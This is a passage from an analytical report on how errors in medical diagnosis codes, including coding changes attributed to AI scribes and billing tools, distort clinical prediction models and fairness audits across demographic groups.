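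Adding all the hospitals' other structured data, such as screening answers, drugs given and other psychiatric diagnoses, raised the overall AUC to 0.965. Adding scores that a language model produced from the notes raised it to 0.977. With both additions, the gap between the best and worst of 20 demographic groups shrank from 0.285 to 0.100. The AUC rose to about 0.96 for Black boys and for Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12, and to 0.933 for patients with an intellectual disability.

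Some of this improvement was bound to happen because the annotators based their labels on the same notes that the language model used. If a child said nothing about suicide, both the annotators and the model would miss it. This may happen more often in some groups than in others. The 2024 paper cites research in which Black preteens were less likely than others to report suicidal thoughts, although they had attempted suicide just as often.

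Every child in these studies saw a clinician, and the notes contained evidence for every case the annotators found. The missing codes must therefore come from the clinician's choice of diagnosis or from the coding of the notes, but the studies cannot separate the two. Edgcomb and colleagues list stigma, payment practices, clinicians' biases and the patient's underlying disorder as possible reasons. For instance, a boy who arrives angry and aggressive may get a code for his behaviour, while his suicidal remark appears only in the notes.

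### Schizophrenia in place of a mood disorder

If clinicians interpret the same symptoms differently in Black and white patients, the codes can match the charts perfectly and still be wrong more often for one group. Psychiatric diagnoses are especially vulnerable to this problem because no blood test or scan can distinguish schizophrenia from a severe mood disorder with psychotic symptoms.

Gara, Vega and colleagues tested whether clinicians' diagnoses differed by patients' race in *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment in Patients With Affective Disorders* (2012). Experts who did not know the patients' race judged whether each patient had a serious mood disorder. Clinicians had diagnosed schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in white patients, even after the researchers adjusted for the experts' verdict and for age, sex, income, education and study site.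 The two groups had similarly severe depressive and manic symptoms but differed in the severity of their psychotic symptoms, so the clinicians may have been responding partly to a real difference, or giving psychotic symptoms more weight than mood symptoms.

A later study by Gara and colleagues, *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses at an Outpatient Behavioral Health Clinic* (2019), used a clinic's routine screening for depression. Among patients with a schizophrenia diagnosis, Black patients were more likely than white patients to screen positive for major depression. This is weaker evidence, because people with schizophrenia can also be depressed and a screening questionnaire does not establish a diagnosis.

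This kind of mistake gives one patient two wrong labels, a false positive for schizophrenia and a false negative for the mood disorder. A model trained on the codes would overestimate Black patients' risk of schizophrenia and underestimate their risk of depression or bipolar disorder.

### Dementia that goes unrecorded

Researchers can find people with undiagnosed dementia because some surveys test older people's memory whether or not they have sought help. One such survey, the Health and Retirement Study, interviews a national sample of older Americans every two years, and researchers can link its data to Medicare claims.

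Qian, Li and Chen (2026), in *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, identified 3,429 people aged 65 or over who appeared from interviews to have dementia. They called a diagnosis timely if a dementia code appeared in the person's claims between three years before and one year after the interview that first indicated the disease. By this measure, 55.7 percent of white, 49.1 percent of Black and 46.1 percent of Hispanic patients got a timely diagnosis. When the code came late, the average delay was 37 months for white patients, 44 for Black patients and 55 for Hispanic patients.

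Adjusted for age, sex and health, the odds of a timely diagnosis for Black patients were 0.71 times those for white patients. Adjusting also for income, education, neighbourhood and access to care raised the ratio to 0.92, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. For Hispanic patients, the ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.90. Education mattered most and statistically accounted for 48 percent of the gap between Black and white patients and 62 percent of the gap between Hispanic and white patients. Whether a patient had seen a dementia specialist accounted for only about 6 percent of either gap. The researchers estimated each factor separately, so the shares overlap. They suggest that people with less schooling may be less likely to recognise early symptoms and see a doctor about them.

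Other studies suggest that a lack of visits is not the main problem. In *Correlates of missed or late versus timely diagnosis of dementia*, Chen, Power and colleagues (2025) followed people in Chicago-based research cohorts who had yearly assessments. Among the 710 who developed dementia, Black participants had about twice the odds of a late or missed diagnosis in their claims (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 3.82), but the number of health care visits made no difference to the timing of diagnosis. *Black adults less likely to receive a diagnosis of dementia, study finds*, from McKnight's, describes a study of more than 3,400 people in which 24 percent of Black and 31 percent of white participants had a diagnosis within 36 months of onset. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for use of health care and other common barriers.

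What happens during the visits may matter more. *Examine Race/Ethnicity Disparities in Perception, Intention, and Screening of Dementia* summarises Tsoy and colleagues' study of 10,472 Californians on Medicare with no earlier diagnosis. Doctors recorded mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, as the first diagnosis for 23 percent of white patients, 18 percent of Black, 16 percent of Hispanic and 12 percent of Asian patients. Healio's *Racial, ethnic minorities receive inequitable dementia care* (2021) reports that these minority patients were also less likely to get a comprehensive evaluation. Everyone in the study was eventually diagnosed, so it measures how early and how thoroughly doctors investigated, not how many cases they missed.

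Studies disagree on whether codes miss more dementia in minority patients. *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* (Gianattasio, Steffan and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims of 7,901 participants in the Health and Retirement Study with dementia status estimated from the 2018 interviews. Codes found half of the people with dementia, and the researchers saw no difference in missed cases by race or ethnicity. Their table implies that codes found about 53 percent of Black, 52 percent of Hispanic and 49 percent of white people with dementia.

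False dementia codes did differ by ethnicity. About 5.6 percent of Hispanic people without dementia had a dementia code, compared with 2.7 percent of white people. Codes were also more accurate for people with more than a high school education, both in identifying dementia and in ruling it out. According to the paper's text, codes were more likely to miss dementia in women, but its table shows the opposite, with a sensitivity of about 53 percent for women and 44 percent for men. Sensitivity also varied by region, from 36 percent in the Pacific states to 60 percent in the states around Tennessee and Alabama, though this may partly be due to chance (p = 0.06).

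This result is compatible with the findings about delay. Qian and colleagues asked whether a code appeared near the onset of dementia, while Gianattasio and colleagues looked at everyone who had dementia in 2018, including people who had been ill for years. If Black patients get the code later but most do get it, the gap will be clear in the first comparison and small in the second. The delay is the bigger concern for a model that predicts a patient's next diagnosis, because the model learns from the date of the first code. The methods also differ in other ways. For example, Qian and colleagues excluded members of private Medicare Advantage plans, among whom codes identified 46 percent of dementia cases, compared with 52 percent in traditional Medicare.

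The studies also depend on how well memory tests work in each group. *Non-literacy biased, culturally fair cognitive detection tool in primary care patients* found that the usual cut-off scores on one common test, set in mostly white populations, were too high for a sample of mostly Black or Hispanic people. Cut-offs that are too high label some healthy people as having dementia, and if those people have no code, the codes will seem to have missed them. Low education can have the same effect because it tends to lower test scores, so part of what Qian and colleagues attribute to education could be error in the tests. Gianattasio and colleagues used separate cut-offs by race to reduce the problem. But the developers of their method had formal dementia assessments for only 856 people, few of them Hispanic, which makes the finding about false codes in Hispanic people uncertain.

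Bhattacharyya, Barnes and colleagues (2025) compared dementia codes with research diagnoses based on clinical assessments in *Evaluating linked ICD-10 Medicare claims data*. The codes agreed less well with these diagnoses for people from racial minorities, older people, and people with depressive symptoms or a past stroke. Overall, there is fairly strong evidence that Black patients are diagnosed later, but mixed evidence that codes permanently miss more of them.

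### Who receives the long COVID code

Who receives a new diagnosis code depends heavily on which doctors know about it and which patients see those doctors. American clinicians got a code for long COVID, U09.9, in October 2021. In *Coding long COVID* (2023), Pfaff, Madlock-Brown and colleagues used a national collection of health records to describe the patients who received it. These patients were disproportionately female, white and non-Hispanic, and tended to live in areas with little poverty or unemployment.

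The study had no independent evidence of who had long COVID, so it can't show how many patients in each group had the condition but not the code. Women may really develop long COVID more often. It is less clear why people in prosperous areas would, but they may be more likely to get the code, since a patient with lasting fatigue needs a doctor who has time to investigate it and is willing to attribute it to an infection months earlier. A model trained on U09.9 would learn to predict long COVID in the kinds of patients who had already received the diagnosis.

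Income can also affect older codes. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) reports that patients with low incomes get fewer tests for some chronic diseases and are more likely to have their care spread over several institutions with separate records. A missing code is therefore weaker evidence of good health for them than for other patients.

### When the definition favours one group

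The rule researchers use to decide who has a disease can increase or reduce these differences. In *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness*, Sun, Bhave and colleagues (2022) applied five published definitions of Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the bowel) and three of type 2 diabetes to the records of a large New York hospital. They compared men with women and Black patients with white patients.

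| Definition | What it requires | Higher sensitivity for |
|---|---|---|
| Crohn's: Thirumurthi, Stepaniuk | A code from a hospital stay or emergency visit | Men, Black patients |
| Crohn's: HERA, Benchimol | Codes from any setting, including clinics (Benchimol: five in four years) | Women, white patients (in general) |
| Diabetes: LEGEND | A diabetes drug other than insulin, and an HbA1c test | Women, Black patients |
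| Diabetes: PheKB | A drug from a narrower list without insulin, and a blood sugar or HbA1c result | Men, white patients |
| Diabetes: Miller | Any diabetes drug, including insulin, and an HbA1c test | About equal |

No group had consistently higher sensitivity across the Crohn's definitions, but sensitivity varied with the care setting a definition required. Sun and colleagues think men and Black patients at this hospital more often got their diagnosis or care during an emergency or a hospital stay, and women and white patients more often in a clinic. A researcher who accepts only hospital codes, perhaps because they seem more reliable, would therefore miss more of the women and white patients.

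The Miller definition of diabetes had the most similar sensitivity across groups, but its PPV was higher for men and for Black patients. Fairness researchers call equal sensitivity "equality of opportunity" and equal PPV "predictive rate parity". Sun and colleagues say the other two definitions have uneven sensitivity because they exclude insulin. This can only be part of the explanation, because both definitions exclude insulin but are more sensitive for opposite groups.

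A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Sun and colleagues had no chart review, so they counted patients as truly ill if most of the definitions selected them. The Miller and LEGEND definitions each selected more than 125,000 diabetes patients and PheKB only 6,155, so most of the patients counted as ill were those whom both Miller and LEGEND had selected. All three definitions also require a drug and a laboratory test, so none of them selects a patient who has diabetes but has never had either, and the comparison does not count that patient as missed.

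All five definitions produced a lower rate of Crohn's disease in Black patients than in white patients, although research that Sun and colleagues cite suggests the true rates are about equal. They suspect that unequal access to care explains the difference. If they are right, the definitions would still under-count Black patients even if their sensitivity against the majority vote were equal in both groups.

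Few validation studies would reveal a problem like this. Sun and colleagues cite a review of 33 validation studies of heart attack definitions. All 33 estimated PPV, but only 11 reported sensitivity and only 5 reported specificity. Since so few studies report sensitivity and specificity even for all patients together, Sun and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of published definitions lack these estimates for separate groups.

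The expense of reviewing charts is a likely reason. A team needs about 356 confirmed cases per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity when it is 70 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other. For a disease that affects 2 percent of patients, finding that many cases means reading nearly 18,000 randomly chosen charts per group.

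## Studies of billing: when codes change and patients do not

Researchers can also test diagnosis codes without reviewing medical charts, by looking for cases where recorded illness changes but patients' health does not. If people acquire more diagnoses after they move to another city or switch insurers, and nothing suggests that they have become sicker, the codes must partly reflect the city or the insurer. These studies use insurance claims, often millions of them, and can detect differences in how hard doctors look for illness, which chart reviews mostly miss. However, they rarely show whether patients in one city have too many diagnoses or patients in the other have too few.

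A rise in coding intensity is not necessarily upcoding, because doctors may be recording real illnesses more completely. Many writers use the terms more loosely. Joiner, Lin and Pantano (2024), in *Upcoding in medicare*, found a wide range of definitions of upcoding. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, quotes one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that covers any coding at a higher level of complexity than the patient would have been assigned if payment did not depend on the coding. Under that definition, a hospital that begins to record a real illness because doing so now raises its payment is upcoding. Some studies with "upcoding" in the title have therefore measured coding intensity.

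### Patients who move

Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, followed people on Medicare who moved between 2001 and 2003. They sorted the 306 US hospital regions into fifths by Medicare spending on patients in their last six months of life, which they used as a measure of how intensively local doctors practise. Older people are unlikely to know how their new region ranks, so those who leave a region for a high-intensity one should be about as healthy as those who leave the same region for a low-intensity one.

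Records from before the move mostly supported this. Among people who started in the lowest fifth, those about to move to a higher-intensity region averaged 0.55 of nine serious chronic conditions on file, and those about to move within the lowest fifth averaged 0.59. Over the next three years, the number of diagnoses rose by 100.8 percent in the first group and 61.7 percent in the second, which works out to roughly 1.10 and 0.95 conditions per person. Song and colleagues counted a condition only if it appeared on a hospital record or on two physician claims at least a week apart, so requiring a second code does not remove the effect.

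For each fifth that people moved up in a ranking of regions by intensity of care, their Medicare risk scores rose by an extra 5.9 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 6.7). At that rate, a move from the lowest fifth to the highest would add about 24 percent. Laboratory tests and scans followed the same pattern, which suggests that doctors in high-intensity regions record more disease partly because they test for it more.

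Song and colleagues analysed only 51,914 of the 255,264 people who moved. They left out anyone who died within three years, joined a private plan, moved again or got more than a tenth of their care away from home, though adding this last group back made little difference. The comparison is also weaker for people who started in the highest fifth, because those who moved within it already had more conditions on file than those who left it (0.96 against 0.79).

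In *Adjusting Risk Adjustment*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues (2017) used the same idea to estimate how much of the regional variation in recorded illness comes from doctors' habits. They looked at the period just before and after each patient moved. Chronic disease usually develops slowly, so a jump in recorded illness just after a move probably reflects the new doctors' habits. They concluded that diagnostic practices account for 50 percent of the regional variation in measured health.

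They then calculated a correction to the risk scores for each region. The corrections ranged from a 13 percent reduction in Miami to a 10 percent increase in St. Paul, Minnesota. In Texas, patients in McAllen looked 25 percent sicker than patients in El Paso before the correction and 15 percent sicker after it. In general, doctors diagnosed more intensively in regions where people were less healthy, so the codes exaggerated real differences in health.

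Little of this may be upcoding, because Song and colleagues studied only people in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors and other providers. Doctors in Miami may be finding real disease that doctors in St. Paul miss, or they may be diagnosing mild abnormalities that would never have caused trouble. The corrections put the regions on a common scale but do not show which explanation is right.

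### Insurers and nursing facilities paid by diagnosis

Private Medicare plans have a direct financial reason to record more illness. But comparing risk scores between private plans and traditional Medicare would be misleading, because people who choose private plans may be healthier or sicker than those who do not. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by using the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. Suppose a county has 1,000 people with an average score of 1.0 in traditional Medicare, and 200 of them join private plans. If the plans record illness in the same way as traditional Medicare, the county's average stays at 1.0 whether the healthy or the sick switched. If the plans record 10 percent more illness, the average rises to about 1.02.

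Geruso and Layton estimated that people in private Medicare plans have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. In 2025 MedPAC reported that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to the plans, according to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Upcoding" is the association's word, and some of the excess may come from recording real illness more fully.

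CMS, which runs Medicare, has tried to make payments less sensitive to coding. It phased in a new formula for risk scores from 2024 to 2026. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026) applied the old and new formulas to data from 2021 in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*. Scores were 5.8 percent lower on average under the new formula, but the drop varied substantially between insurers. The rule against counting most diagnoses that come only from chart reviews takes effect in 2027. Each change gives plans less reason to record some diagnoses, so their members' codes may shift again without any change in the members' health.

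Nursing facilities provide a cleaner test of how payment affects coding, because hospitals have usually just recorded diagnoses for the same patients. In October 2019, Medicare began to pay skilled nursing facilities, where many people recover after a hospital stay, according to patients' clinical characteristics instead of the amount of therapy they received. *Too Sick to be True?* (2026) compared the facilities' codes with the hospitals' codes from 2018 to 2021. After Medicare announced the change, the facilities recorded an average of 0.83 more diagnoses than the trend in hospitals would have predicted, an increase of 7.1 percent. A summary score of accompanying illnesses rose by 13.6 percent. Excluding the year between the announcement and the first new payments, the increases were 10.6 and 21.7 percent, so coding seems to have changed most after the new payments began. Some of the new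 diagnoses may have been real illnesses that the facilities had little reason to list before.

Hospitals' own coding was also growing more intense well before they had generative AI. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis by Crespin and colleagues of 37.9 million discharges in five American states. Discharges at the highest intensity level had become more common. Crespin and colleagues estimated that new coding habits explained as much as two-thirds of that increase and brought hospitals an extra $14.6 billion in 2019.

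### Anaemia after childbirth

Two kinds of AI tool now affect hospital codes. Ambient scribes draft notes from the conversation between clinician and patient. Coding software searches the notes, laboratory results and lists of past problems for further diagnoses to bill.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, argues that these tools are raising its members' costs. In its March 2026 report, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 from insurers with about 62 million members. They looked at types of admission for which insurers pay more when the patient has a complication or a serious accompanying illness. The share of these admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent in the tenth of hospitals with the largest increase,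 and from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the other hospitals.

One of the codes behind the increase was D62, for anaemia caused by sudden blood loss. Heavy bleeding after childbirth can cause it, and severe cases need a blood transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals where the share of maternity admissions with this code had grown by more than 30 percent with the rest:

| | D62 on file, Q2 2022 | D62 on file, Q1 2025 | Transfusion, Q2 2022 | Transfusion, Q1 2025 |
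|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the high-growth hospitals, transfusion rates rose by half while use of the code tripled, although Wennberg and colleagues describe them as relatively flat. These hospitals had about 5 coded cases for each transfusion in 2022 and about 10 in 2025, while the ratio at the other hospitals stayed between 7 and 8. The researchers picked the high-growth hospitals for their growth in this code, which guaranteed a large rise in its use. But they did not pick them by transfusions, so the change in the ratio is still informative.

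The high-growth hospitals recorded the code about half as often as the others in 2022, so some of them had probably been missing cases. Catching up could explain a rise from 4 percent to about 8 percent, but not the further rise to 12.3 percent, unless the other hospitals were also still missing many cases.

One insurer in the federation audited charts at a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions with the code had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024, one of the most extreme increases. The reviewers, who included the insurer's own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the strongest evidence of upcoding in the report because the reviewers checked the diagnosis itself. But the audit covers a single system that the insurer chose as an outlier, and the report doesn't give the number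 of charts or the criteria.

Even this audit is consistent with some improvement in coding. If just under 20 percent of the cases coded in 2024 were real, those real cases would make up about 4.7 percent of maternity admissions, more than the 2.9 percent that had the code in 2022. The system could have begun to record some cases it used to miss while also adding false codes to almost a fifth of its maternity patients.

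### The estimate of $942 million

The association published a second analysis in September 2026. Its main estimate, reported by Reuters in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), is that more complex coding of hospital stays cost the association's insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for a partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for too much acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Anaemia codes also rose, again without more transfusions.

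Neither analysis shows how much of the increase AI caused. The March report relies on timing, since the codes rose while hospitals were adopting the tools. In an autumn 2024 survey it cites, 60 percent of 43 non-profit hospital respondents were testing or using ambient scribes, and 45 percent were testing or using autonomous coding. The report does not compare codes at hospitals with and without the tools. Its cost estimate compares spending in 2024–2025 with what the insurers would have spent if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its earlier level, so it counts any real increase in illness as a coding effect.

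Razia Hashmi, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged that there "may be an element of correct coding", but she thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals and software companies say that the tools find illness that clinicians had been leaving out of the record. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that vendors say the tools correct years of under-documentation. The chart reviews also show that codes often miss cases, so a tool that improves coding by reading the whole record should find many more real diagnoses and raise the number of codes.

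The absence of transfusions is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for hospital finance managers, points out in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many cases of anaemia after childbirth with iron, other drugs or observation. The insurers' own figures support this. Even at the hospitals where use of the code hardly changed, there was only about one transfusion for every seven coded cases.

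Cheryl Ericson, a nurse and coding specialist at a consultancy, argues in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that a hospital may be following the coding rules when it records anaemia without giving blood. The rules allow a secondary diagnosis if it required evaluation, tests, treatment, a longer stay or extra nursing. The first treatment for heavy bleeding after birth is fluids and drugs that make the womb contract, rather than a transfusion. Ericson accepts that some hospitals may over-report anaemia, and says she would not ask a doctor to consider the diagnosis based on routine blood counts alone.

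The American Hospital Association adds that hospital patients have become sicker, because the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. Ageing is a poor explanation for why anaemia codes tripled in maternity wards within three years. The association also cites a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is an average of payment weights that depend on the codes, so it would also rise if hospitals coded more intensively and patients were no sicker.

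HFMA describes a study by Trilliant Health, an analytics company, of six hospitals and health systems that had announced they were using ambient scribes. Billing for office visits shifted towards the higher-paying levels between 2018 and 2024. Trilliant thought fraud unlikely, since it would require a conspiracy involving toolmakers or doctors at unrelated organisations. Trilliant may well be right, but software that suggests a diagnosis after every low laboratory result could add unsupported codes without anyone intending to cheat, and these would affect a model trained on the codes in the same way as deliberate errors.

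Insurers, hospitals and vendors all have money at stake in the dispute. Insurers pay the claims, and the American Hospital Association notes that some of them describe their own members as sicker when that raises what they receive. Hospitals earn more from complex admissions, and vendors sell the tools partly on that basis. Wennberg and colleagues quote a vendor that promises an extra $13,000 per clinician each year. Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that one health system saw a similar gain of $1,004 a month per provider, or about $12,000 a year.

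Researchers outside the two industries tend to think that both explanations are partly right. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota told a conference that the truth was probably somewhere in between. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate, but that some conditions raise the payment even though they do not matter clinically (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Codes for those conditions are accurate but do not show that the patient needs more care.

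### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Claims alone cannot distinguish better recording from upcoding. Imagine a hospital with 1,000 births, in which 150 of the mothers have anaemia by a fixed clinical standard:

| | Mothers with the code | Of these, mothers with anaemia | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40 | 36 | 24% | 90% |
| After, if the tool finds missed illness | 120 | 108 | 72% | 90% |
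| After, if the tool adds unsupported codes | 120 | 36 | 24% | 30% |

An insurer sees the number of coded mothers rise from 40 to 120 under either explanation. To tell the two apart, reviewers would have to check the records of mothers with and without the code, from before and after the hospital adopted the tool. They would apply one standard to measured blood loss and haemoglobin (the protein in blood that carries oxygen), without knowing the year or whether the patient had the code. The insurer audited only coded cases, so it could estimate PPV but not how many cases the hospital had missed in 2022.

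Researchers would also need the date each hospital switched on each tool. If codes jump at each hospital soon after its start date, but not at similar hospitals that do not yet have the tool, the tool is a likely cause. A health system could get stronger evidence by giving the tool first to a random half of its clinicians.

Another check is whether diagnoses that bring in no extra money are also recorded more often. According to Ericson, Medicare counts about a quarter of diagnosis codes as a complication or serious accompanying illness. A tool that only makes records more complete should increase the use of many of the remaining codes too. If only the codes that raise payment are used more, the software or its users are probably selecting for revenue. The selected diagnoses could still be real, so this check would not replace a chart review.

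### What a change in coding does to a model

Suppose a developer trains a model on 2022 records from the high-growth hospitals to predict which mothers will have anaemia, and its average predicted risk is 4 percent. By early 2025, 12.3 percent of mothers have the code, so an auditor who relies on codes will find that the model predicts only about a third as many cases as the hospitals record. If the increase is upcoding, the model may still be about right, and retraining it on the new codes would make it worse. If the hospitals used to miss most cases, the model was wrong from the start, and an audit against the 2022 codes would not have revealed the error.

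D62 also changes meaning as a model input. At the high-growth hospitals, at most about one in five mothers with the code can have had a transfusion in 2022, and at most about one in ten in 2025. A model that learned from older records to treat D62 as a sign of heavy bleeding would therefore overestimate the danger to many mothers who get the code now. This could happen even if every new code is correct, because the cases doctors used to leave uncoded were probably milder.

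Training on both periods together does not solve the problem. A model that ignores dates will learn an average of the two meanings. One that uses dates can adjust to a past change but not to the next one, and more changes are likely. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

If different groups of patients use different hospitals, a difference in coding between hospitals turns into a difference between groups. Take the anaemia figures again, and suppose that 80 percent of the mothers in group A give birth at high-growth hospitals and 20 percent at the others, while for group B the shares are reversed. Each hospital codes both groups in the same way. The share of mothers with an anaemia code would be:

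| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Q1 2025 | 11.5% | 9.0% |

Group B looks less healthy in 2022 and group A looks less healthy in 2025, even if neither group has changed. A model trained on the 2022 records would rank the groups in the opposite order from one trained on the 2025 records. An auditor could find the cause by comparing the groups within each hospital, where there would be no gap.

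Insurers can create the same kind of difference, since private Medicare plans record more illness for the same people. But in Gianattasio and colleagues' dementia study, codes identified a smaller share of cases in private plans than in traditional Medicare. A group with many members in private plans could therefore look sicker than it is on a general risk score, even while its codes undercount a particular disease such as dementia.

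Regional differences correlate with race. Song and colleagues' figures for people who did not move imply that about 25 percent of Black patients lived in the highest-intensity fifth of regions and 5 percent in the lowest, compared with about 18 and 22 percent of everyone else. If each step up from one fifth to the next raises risk scores by 5.9 percent for both groups, where they live would make Black patients look about 3 percent sicker than other patients in the same health. These figures come from the early 2000s and cover only traditional Medicare. Late dementia diagnoses have the opposite effect, making Black patients look healthier than they are, so in a national comparison the two errors could partly cancel out and make the codes look fairer than they are.

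## Theory: how coding error passes into predictions and audits

The same coding error causes different problems depending on whether the code is the label the model learns to predict, the standard the auditor checks predictions against, or an input to the model. A worked example shows how large each effect can be and why correcting one can make another worse.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a certain disease. Healthy patients never get the code for it, but 90 percent of ill patients have it in A and only 60 percent in B. Edgcomb and colleagues found a gap of about this size between young teenagers and the youngest children. The records therefore show 180 ill patients in A and 120 in B.

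The example also assumes that there are as many patients in A as in B at every level of true risk, that chance fluctuations are small enough to ignore, and that ill patients within each group receive the code at random. The last assumption is the least realistic, and some of the results depend on it.

### When the model learns from codes

Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, given everything in their history. Let s be the sensitivity of the code and f its false positive rate. A patient can get the code by being ill and correctly coded, which has probability s × p, or by being healthy and wrongly coded, which has probability f × (1 − p). Adding the two gives

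P(code) = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

A model trained on codes estimates P(code), although its users want p. In the example f is zero, so a model that can tell the groups apart multiplies the true risk by 0.9 in A and by 0.6 in B. It scores a true risk of 50 percent as 45 percent in A and 30 percent in B. If a clinic offers extra care to everyone who scores above 40 percent, a patient with this risk qualifies in A but not in B. The true risk needed to qualify is 44 percent in A and 67 percent in B.

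This model still looks well calibrated when checked against codes. It also ranks patients correctly within each group, since multiplying every risk in a group by the same number does not change their order. The harm appears only when patients from both groups compete for the same care.

Suppose instead that the model cannot tell the groups apart. It learns an average across the two and scores a true risk of 50 percent as 37.5 percent in both. Patients with the same risk now get the same score, but an auditor who uses codes will report that the model underestimates risk in A and overestimates it in B. If the developer then adds group membership as an input, the apparent problem disappears and the model again favours A.

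*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) tested a model that predicts spending, using synthetic data that mimic the records behind a real care management programme. Spending understates the needs of Black patients because they have had less access to care. When the model did not use race, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Adding race equalised the two groups' spending at the programme's threshold but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The analysis treated recorded chronic conditions as an unbiased measure of health. If records miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap was larger.

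False codes raise the predicted risk. If 5 percent of healthy patients in B also had the code, the model would predict a risk of 32.5 percent for patients whose true risk is 50 percent, which is still far too low. But it would predict about 6 percent for patients whose true risk is 2 percent. Below a true risk of about 11 percent, false codes outnumber missing ones, so the model overestimates risk. The sickest patients in a group can therefore get too little care while the healthiest get too many tests.

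*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much training on codes worsens predictions for real patients. It used data from 186,449 members of UK Biobank, which tested everyone's blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor would have ordered it. No diagnosis or relevant treatment was recorded for 19 percent of people with blood values in the range for diabetes, 32 percent of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62 percent of those in the range for anaemia. The team trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood test results, then used each model to select the 10 percent of undiagnosed people most worth testing.

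The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26 percent fewer people with diabetes-range values, 23 percent fewer with kidney disease and 29 percent fewer with anaemia than the models trained on blood tests. Finding one case of anaemia took 15 tests with the models trained on diagnoses, 11 with those trained on blood tests and 33 with random testing. Part of this difference arises because the two kinds of model were trained on different sets of people. When Jeong and colleagues used the same people for both and only added positive blood tests to the recorded diagnoses, the models trained on diagnoses alone found 8 to 20 percent fewer cases than those trained on both.

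For diabetes, the whole loss fell on non-white participants. The model trained on records selected 26 percent of undiagnosed non-white people for testing and found 32 percent of the cases among them. The model trained on blood tests selected 74 percent and found 89 percent of the cases, but this required much more testing, and only about 3 percent of those selected had a diabetes-range value. The blood marker may also run higher in South Asian and Black people than in other people with the same blood sugar, so the blood-test label, though better, may also have differential error.

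### When the auditor checks against codes

Now take a model that is fair by a common standard. In both groups it flags 70 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. An auditor who had the truth would get the same results for A and B, but one who has only codes would not:

| | Truth, either group | Codes, group A | Codes, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as ill | 200 | 180 | 120 |
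| Of these, flagged | 140 | 126 | 84 |
| Counted as healthy | 800 | 820 | 880 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 94 | 136 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| PPV | 64% | 57% | 38% |
| NPV | 92% | 93% | 95% |

In B, 80 ill patients have no code. The model correctly flags 56 of them, but the auditor counts these as false alarms, which raises the apparent false positive rate and lowers the apparent PPV. If no healthy patient has the code, the apparent PPV equals the true PPV multiplied by the code's sensitivity, so it falls in proportion to the share of ill patients without a code. The apparent NPV rises because the auditor counts the 24 ill patients missed by both the model and the coders as correct predictions. An auditor will therefore conclude that the model serves B much worse if they compare PPV, but slightly better if they compare NPV.

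*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reports a similar ordering from experiments on 14 datasets common in fairness research. Comparisons of PPV were less robust to errors in the outcome than comparisons of false positive or false negative rates. Comparisons of the share of people flagged in each group were more robust than either, as expected, since they do not use the outcome. Even small errors could make the original fairness result meaningless.

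The sensitivity in the table is correct for two reasons. There are no false codes, so everyone the auditor counts as ill is ill. Ill patients also receive the code at random, so the 120 coded patients in B are a random sample of the 200 who are ill. A model that flags 70 percent of all ill patients will also flag about 70 percent of a random sample of them.

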